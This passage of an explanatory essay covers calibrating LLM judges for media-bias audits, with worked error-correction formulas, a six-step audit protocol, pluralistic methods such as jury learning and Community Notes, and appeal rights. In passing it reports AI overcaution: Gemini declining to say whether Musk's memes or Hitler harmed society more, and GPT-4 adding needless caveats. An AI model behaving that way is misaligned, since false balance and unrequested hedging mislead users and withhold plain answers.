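Suppose a judge flags 40 of 100 articles, and the auditor calibrates it against two panels. Panel A objects only to open partisanship, and panel B also objects to loaded wording. Against panel A the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70. Against panel B the figures are 0.70 and 0.90. The corrected rates are:

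Panel A: (0.40 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%

Panel B: (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%

The table shows what each panel would make of the same 40 flags.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles the panel calls biased | 20 | 50 |
| Flags the panel accepts | 16 | 35 |
| Flags the panel rejects | 24 | 5 |
| Biased articles the judge missed | 4 | 15 |

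Both calculations are right. The same judge output supports an estimate that a fifth of the articles are biased, using panel A's labels, and an estimate that half are, using panel B's. More data won't make the two estimates agree. If the judge flags 4,000 of 10,000 articles, and each panel has labelled 100 biased and 100 unbiased ones, the 95% intervals are about 4% to 34% for panel A and 41% to 59% for panel B.

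The judge agrees with panel B on 80 articles and with panel A on only 72, which shows that panel B's standard is closer to the judge's but gives an auditor no reason to think it is better. Calibration corrects a judge's errors relative to a given panel, so it can't show which panel to use. Lee and colleagues assume that the labellers either agree or have a procedure for settling their disagreements, so someone has to choose the panel's members before the formula can be useful.

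The correction doesn't fix individual verdicts either. The auditor learns that panel A would reject 24 of the 40 flags, but not which 24, so an author whose article the judge flagged is no better off. Asking the judge to point to the offending words may not help much. Outside one very easy category, the models in *BAIT* nearly matched human agreement on whether an article contained a trigger, but reached only about a third of the human level on where the trigger was.

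An auditor who only wants the overall share of biased articles is sometimes better off without the judge. If panel A labelled 200 randomly chosen articles and called 20% of them biased, the interval would run from about 14% to 26%, much narrower than the 4% to 34% that the judge gave with the same number of labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal needs both to be above about 0.85 to improve on the panel's own count. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier task, even the small GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

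*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 37 labelling tasks in published social science. Analyses that used just 100 human labels found effects that weren't there about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for analyses that added model labels without correction. Correction reduced these false findings but made the analyses miss many more real effects. The models tested are now old, and better judges should need less correction.

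### Comparing left and right outlets

The denominator in the formula, q1 + q0 − 1, measures how well a judge's flags distinguish biased texts from unbiased ones. If sensitivity is 0.60 and specificity is 0.40, the judge flags 60% of the biased texts and 60% of the unbiased ones, the denominator is zero, and no correction is possible. When the denominator is just above zero, small errors in the flag rate cause large errors in the corrected rate. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the corrected rate by 1.7 points if the denominator is 0.60 and by 10 points if it is 0.10.

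*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with answers to multiple-choice exams, which can be checked against an answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, read two models' reasoning without their final answers and decided whether it led to the correct answer. On biology questions answered by Gemma 3, the correction's denominator was only 0.09, and the corrected estimate of Gemma's accuracy was 57.5%, with an interval from 0% to 100%.

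The second warning is that error rates measured on one model's answers can distort a comparison with another model. Human labels are expensive, so an auditor may measure a judge's errors once and use the same rates for everyone. Fiedler tried this by correcting the biology scores of both Gemma and Qwen 2.5 with labels for Qwen alone. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge, Mistral Large, had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so using Qwen's rates counted many of the judge's mistakes as Gemma's.

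The same thing could happen to newspapers. Suppose a panel would call 30% of the articles in both a left-wing and a right-wing outlet biased. The right-wing outlet quotes more angry politicians, and the judge sometimes mistakes their views for the reporter's, so it catches more of that outlet's biased articles and also flags more of its unbiased ones:

| | Left-wing outlet | Right-wing outlet |
|---|---|---|
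| Panel calls biased | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Judge flags | 28% | 38% |
| Corrected with the left-wing outlet's figures | 30% | 47% |
| Corrected with each outlet's own figures | 30% | 30% |

An auditor who labelled only left-wing articles would report a 17-point gap between two equally biased outlets, which is worse than the 10-point gap in the raw flags. When the same figures are used for both outlets, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by the denominator, here 10 / 0.60, so the correction magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two outlets. If the auditor labelled only right-wing articles, the gap would be just as large, but the left-wing outlet's rate would appear to be 13%.

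A test for unequal errors may not catch the problem. On Fiedler's maths questions, the two models were almost tied and the judge's overall quality didn't differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. An auditor therefore needs separate labels most when outlets have nearly equal rates.

Separate labels also allow a steadier correction. It starts with the panel's rate for a random sample of one outlet's articles, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's flag rates for all the articles and for the sample. A poor judge gets little weight, so the estimate stays close to the panel's rate instead of varying widely. This was the most reliable method in Fiedler's comparisons, but on biology it still put Gemma 14.9 points ahead instead of 4.8.

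### A protocol for calibrating a bias audit

The following steps would let an auditor measure a judge's errors and let other people check the result.

1. Collect blind labels. The panel should label the texts before seeing the judge's verdicts, unlike the Media Bias Detector's first checkers, and neither panel nor judge should see the author's name unless the standard requires it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, people who saw a model's suggestions adopted many of them. Testing the model against the resulting labels raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 for some categories. The suggestions didn't even save time.

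2. Sample every outlet and topic. In Dutta and colleagues' study of American television, ABC, CBS and NBC together spent about three-quarters of their airtime on crime and on miscellaneous subjects such as weather and sport. A random sample of their output would contain few segments about abortion or immigration, so it would say little about the judge's errors on those subjects. The auditor needs enough texts from each outlet to estimate its own sensitivity and specificity, and should label extra ones on the topics where accusations of bias are most likely.

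3. Run the judge on the same texts more than once, to see how many verdicts change by chance. A steady judge can still be biased. Six of the eight typed models that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on one set of prompts, and all six were biased on several tests.

4. Reword the prompt without changing the definition of bias. Baumann and colleagues found that by choosing among 18 models and a few paraphrases of the prompt, a researcher could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses that were actually false. In 68% of the cases with a real difference, some combination reversed its direction. The auditor should therefore choose the model and main prompt before seeing any results, and report every version tried. Changing the definition is a separate test. For *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), four models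 rated 300 articles under 24 definitions of bias, with the rest of the prompt held constant, so that any systematic difference came from the definition.

5. Test pairs of texts with the sides swapped. The auditor can take a sentence such as "Democrats blocked the bill to protect their donors", replace "Democrats" with "Republicans", and check whether the verdict changes. The sentence has to be plausible for both parties, or the judge may be reacting to a claim that has become odd. The auditor should also record which side each changed verdict favours. A judge prompt in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), which compares a chatbot's treatment of paired left-wing and right-wing topics, asks for the direction of any difference as well as its size from 0 to 2.

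6. Publish the errors with the result. For each outlet, readers need the raw flag rate, the sensitivity and specificity, the number of human labels, and the corrected rate with its interval. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a formula that gives a better answer. The auditor should also release the labelled texts where copyright allows, so that an outlet that objects to the panel can have other people label the same articles and recalculate its rate.

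## Letting several groups set the standard, and letting authors answer back

If an outlet recruits its own panel to relabel its articles, readers may end up with two bias rates for the same newspaper. A pluralistic audit reports the result under each standard and labels it with the group whose standard it used, because averaging the rates would give a number that neither panel believes. Few audits of human writing do this yet, but researchers and platforms have built ways to collect judgments from people who disagree, mostly about chatbot answers and social media posts.

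### Readers from both parties

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 24 models questions on 30 contentious topics, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. American readers then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which models had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or 18 each.

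Many people find it easier to compare two texts than to score one on an abstract scale, and a standard formula can turn comparisons into positions. If a and b measure how far left texts A and B are, the chance that a reader calls A the further left is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If 75% of readers pick A, then a − b = ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1. Adding 5 to both a and b would leave the predicted 75% unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show where neutral is. Hall's team also asked readers whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and the average of their replies set the zero point.

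*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive because the hostile media effect should have led them to see a slant against their own side. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a rerun from late summer 2025 in which Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers higher in quality when readers had judged them unslanted.

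Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant that readers saw. It also filled the answers with words such as "complex" and "balance". Like the needless caveats GPT-4 added to Wikipedia's sentences, these words may make a text sound fair without making it fairer. Hall accepts that how neutral an answer seems doesn't show whether it is right.

An auditor could apply the method to human writing by removing the outlets' names from two reports of the same event, then publishing each party's ratings separately. The comparison would be rougher than it was for chatbots, which all answered the same question, because two reporters may choose different facts and write at different lengths. It would also be expensive. Hall's team collected about 180,126 / (24 × 30) ≈ 250 evaluations for each model on each topic. At 250 evaluations per article, a newspaper that publishes 50 political articles a day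 would need 12,500 a day, so the method suits a small sample better than a continuous audit.

Divisions other than political party may also matter. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, collected conversations that 23,404 people in the United States and Britain had with 28 models, and found that age was the main source of disagreement about which models they preferred. Preferring a model is different from judging slant, but an auditor who records only readers' parties would miss any split by age.

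### Choosing a jury

Surveying readers about every article is impractical, so an auditor might try to predict what they would think. Most text classifiers learn from the majority's label, which discards the minority's labels. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model to predict each rater's answers separately. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time.

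The person running the system specifies who should fill 12 jury seats, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The software draws real raters who fit the description, predicts how each would score a new comment, and averages the 12 predictions. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median jury's score, along with the share of juries that would have decided differently.

It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose an auditor used the system for slant and counted an average above 1 as biased. If each supporter of a disputed law would give an article 0.6 and each opponent 1.2, a jury of six and six averages 0.9 and clears it. Eight opponents bring the average to exactly 1, so it takes nine to convict:

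(9 × 1.2 + 3 × 0.6) / 12 = 1.05

The author would learn that the jury's verdict didn't depend on one seat, and a critic would learn how lopsided a jury has to be to reach the opposite verdict.

Gordon and colleagues' predictions missed a rater's actual score by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. When 16 online moderators designed their own juries, they gave more seats to groups that were scarce among the original raters. Their juries reversed about 14% of the conventional classifier's decisions, and the reversals were concentrated on comments that people disagreed about.

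The weak point is describing the seats by group. A version of the model given raters' groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81, so groups accounted for less than a third of the improvement from 0.90 to 0.61. Later work is more discouraging. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 147,297 ratings and found that age, gender, race and education added almost nothing to its predictions for new raters. Those details did help with raters in the training data, but mainly those whose unusual combination of traits effectively identified them as individuals. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) also found no significant gain from adding group traits to a model of how individual raters judge toxic content.

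Jury learning avoids part of this problem because it predicts individuals' judgments and uses groups only to choose jurors. Even so, six women on a jury give only their own opinions, and another six may give different ones. People's positions in the dispute are probably a better basis for allocating seats in a bias audit, as the Beirut experiment suggests.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

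Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, has no juries and doesn't ask contributors which party they support. Contributors write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, explain the model that decides this. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 is helpful and 0 unhelpful:

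rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful and i_u is the user's own leniency. The user's viewpoint is f_u, and f_n measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of the range of viewpoints. The model learns both from past ratings. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it. In 2022 a note needed an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear.

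Suppose μ is 0.2, everyone is equally lenient (i_u = 0), and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Two notes get 200 ratings each:

| | First camp: helpful | Second camp: helpful | Overall | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 171 of 180 (95%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 86% | 0.30 |
| Note B | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70% | 0.50 |

For Note A, the two equations are 0.95 = 0.2 + i_n + f_n and 0.05 = 0.2 + i_n − f_n. Adding them removes f_n and gives i_n = 0.30. An earlier version of the system required 84% of ratings to be helpful, so it would have shown Note A and rejected Note B. The new rule does the reverse. (The real model also pulls its estimates towards zero, and pulls i_n five times as hard as the viewpoint terms, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can.)

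Surveys of Twitter users suggest that the rule widened the notes' appeal but left a partisan gap. Democrats found the chosen notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes from simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. In the last survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful.

The drawback is that most notes had no verdict when studied. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters had reached consensus on 11.5% of notes and the rest still needed more ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that notes take an average of 15 hours to be published, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. It also cites evidence that a small fraction of poor raters can keep helpful notes from appearing.

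AI has increased the supply of Community Notes. In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes, though human ratings still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), the team behind the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day has since grown by 86%. In June 2026, their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that raters found helpful. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, their AI writer was first 60% of the time. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people.

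More notes have not made agreement common. Only 8% to 11% of the posts on which the AI writer submitted a note got one rated helpful, whether from the AI or someone else. The AI writer saves volunteers' time by skipping posts that seem unlikely to earn a helpful note and deleting its own notes after as few as three bad ratings. It could learn from this to avoid the posts that divide people most. On X, an AI can also draft a note and contributors can suggest changes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the suggestions improved these notes. But the notes reached helpful status less often than those written by people or AI alone, partly because too few people rated them.

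Agreement across camps is better at confirming bias than at ruling it out. If an auditor flags a passage only when readers from both camps object, the author can't easily blame the other side. The rule would also have blocked both accusations in the Beirut experiment, where each camp thought the news favoured the other. But a camp may refuse to admit an obvious slant in its own favour, or both camps may share a prejudice and so not object to it. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that the rule can suppress fact-checks of political claims even when the evidence is clear. Wojcik and colleagues' model places each user's viewpoint on a single scale, so a minority whose complaint doesn't fall along that scale has little influence.

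An auditor who uses the rule should therefore report "no agreement" as a separate result instead of counting those articles as fair. A 15-hour delay matters less in an audit of last year's coverage than it does on X.

### Panels made of models

A panel of models is much cheaper than a panel of people, but its unanimous verdicts are more reliable when the models make independent mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly call 20% of balanced articles left-leaning. All three will be wrong together on 0.2³ = 0.8% of balanced articles if their mistakes are independent, but on 20% if they make the same mistakes.

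Judge models may share mistakes because their developers draw on much of the same public text. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning and recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A majority vote among such models would keep both errors. Adding a judge from another company helps only if that judge errs on different articles. An auditor can check this by comparing the judges' mistakes on texts that people have labelled.

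Having the models argue doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Chang gives a formula for what a debate does to accuracy. If p is the share of answers that are right beforehand, r the share of wrong answers that the debate repairs, and f the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × f

With p = 0.8, r = 0.3 and f = 0.1, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, even though the debate corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils only 10% of the right ones. A bias auditor can't calculate r or f without first deciding which verdicts are right. In Chang's own news study, the debating models' ratings fell between those of Democratic and Republican raters, but this doesn't show that a position between the two is fair.

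Telling one model to answer as several kinds of people may not bring back the missing variety. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models that rated texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. With no profile in the prompt, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Adding a profile such as "Black" or "woman" tended to move the ratings of instruction-tuned models further from that group's real ratings, especially on offensiveness.

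The shifts looked like stereotypes because they exaggerated how much each group differed from the average rater. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but the matching profile raised the tuned models' scores by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, yet their profile raised the scores by 0.039. The largest models tested had 70 billion parameters and none of the profiles mentioned politics, so current leading models might imitate Republicans or Democrats better. An auditor should check a model's answers against those of real Republicans and Democrats before reporting them as either group's judgment.

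### What an author needs in order to appeal

However the auditor chooses the panel, some verdicts will be wrong, and the author is usually the first to see the error. A useful notice should start by identifying the passage, because an author can't rebut a general charge that an article is "slanted". It should then quote the rule the judge applied and explain why the passage breaks it. The notices that cancelled the humanities grants did none of this, so scholars had nothing specific to rebut.

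The author also needs to know how often the judge is wrong about texts like this one, and according to whom. In the earlier example of one judge and two panels, one panel rejected most of the judge's flags and the other rejected only a few. An author who saw only the second panel's figure would think an appeal was nearly hopeless.

Finally, someone must be able to reverse the verdict. That person should be independent of whoever ordered the audit and should read the passage before seeing the judge's label. De and colleagues found that the AI drafting notes on X was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. Authors will often need to make the second kind of argument, for instance that a word is ordinary in their field, so a model shouldn't review these arguments alone.

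The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives people who post on online platforms some of these rights. It applies when a platform removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms.

| What an author needs | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| The passage | The facts behind the decision, but not necessarily the exact words |
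| The rule | The law or the term of service that the platform relied on |
| The reason | An explanation of the breach, and whether the platform used automated tools |
| The error rate | Indicators of accuracy and possible error in public reports, but not in the notice |
| A person who can reverse the verdict | A free complaints system, open for at least six months, in which qualified staff supervise decisions and software can't decide alone |

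Platforms must promptly reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. The smallest companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

These rights wouldn't apply to most of the audits described so far. The Act covers platforms' restrictions on users' content, so it gives a journalist no claim against a campaign group that calls her article biased. It probably doesn't cover a political label that doesn't change a post's visibility, either. But newspapers and universities could adopt the same procedure voluntarily, and add the passage and the error rate to each notice.

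Appeals can distort an audit's totals. Suppose two outlets each receive 40 flags, of which 10 are wrong. One has lawyers, appeals every flag and ends up with 30. The other appeals none and still has 40, so it looks a third more biased. Outlets also don't appeal when the judge misses biased writing, so those errors stay in the totals. The auditor should correct individual labels after an appeal, but estimate each outlet's rate from a random sample that people have labelled.

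### Objections to pluralistic audits

Critics can fairly object that reporting every group's verdict gives weight to false claims. If one panel calls an article biased for stating that vaccines don't cause autism, its complaint shouldn't be reported as just another perspective. Insights had a similar problem when it had to find an opposing view on a column about the Klan. Chatbots can make the same mistake. In February 2024, Google's Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more.

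The best reply is to check facts first and ask the panels only about what the evidence leaves open, such as emphasis, tone and omitted arguments. In a 2025 paper on AI and politics, Jillian Fisher and colleagues similarly argued that complete political neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it, for example by presenting a range of reasonable views or being open about a system's leanings. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. This is a real drawback, but people who run an audit with a single standard also make that decision, without disclosing it.

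Prejudice is harder to screen out, because a panel can know all the facts and still think an insult is acceptable. If an audit separately reported the verdict of the people a text describes, readers could at least see when the majority had outvoted them. In the Singaporean case, readers would have seen what Malays thought of the post about Malays. An auditor can also refuse to let any panel waive a rule against abuse, provided the audit states that rule openly.

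Someone must still choose the groups, and a partisan could rig an audit by choosing them carefully. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their system would reproduce the views of a racist jury. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting the people affected challenge it, as American lawyers can challenge the improper removal of a juror. The auditor could also choose the groups before seeing any verdicts, and let an accused outlet nominate one more panel whose results appear beside the rest.

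The need to recruit readers limits how many groups an audit can include. With 50 readers in a group, the margin of error on the share who call an article biased is about 14 percentage points. Eight groups of that size would require 400 readers for each article. It makes more sense to start with the groups on each side of the dispute, plus any that the text is about, than to include every demographic category.

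Many readers want one answer, and often they can have it. When Republicans, Democrats and independents all find an article balanced, a one-line label is enough. When the groups split, one overall score would hide their disagreement, which is the most useful result. The label could instead show that 70% of one group and 20% of another called the article biased, with the disputed sentence underneath.

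Editors and officials sometimes have to act on a yes or no. They can decide in advance how to combine the panels' verdicts, and set a stricter rule for worse consequences. One panel's objection might be enough to send a column back to its editor, but cancelling a scholar's grant should require much more than a bias verdict, however many panels agree.
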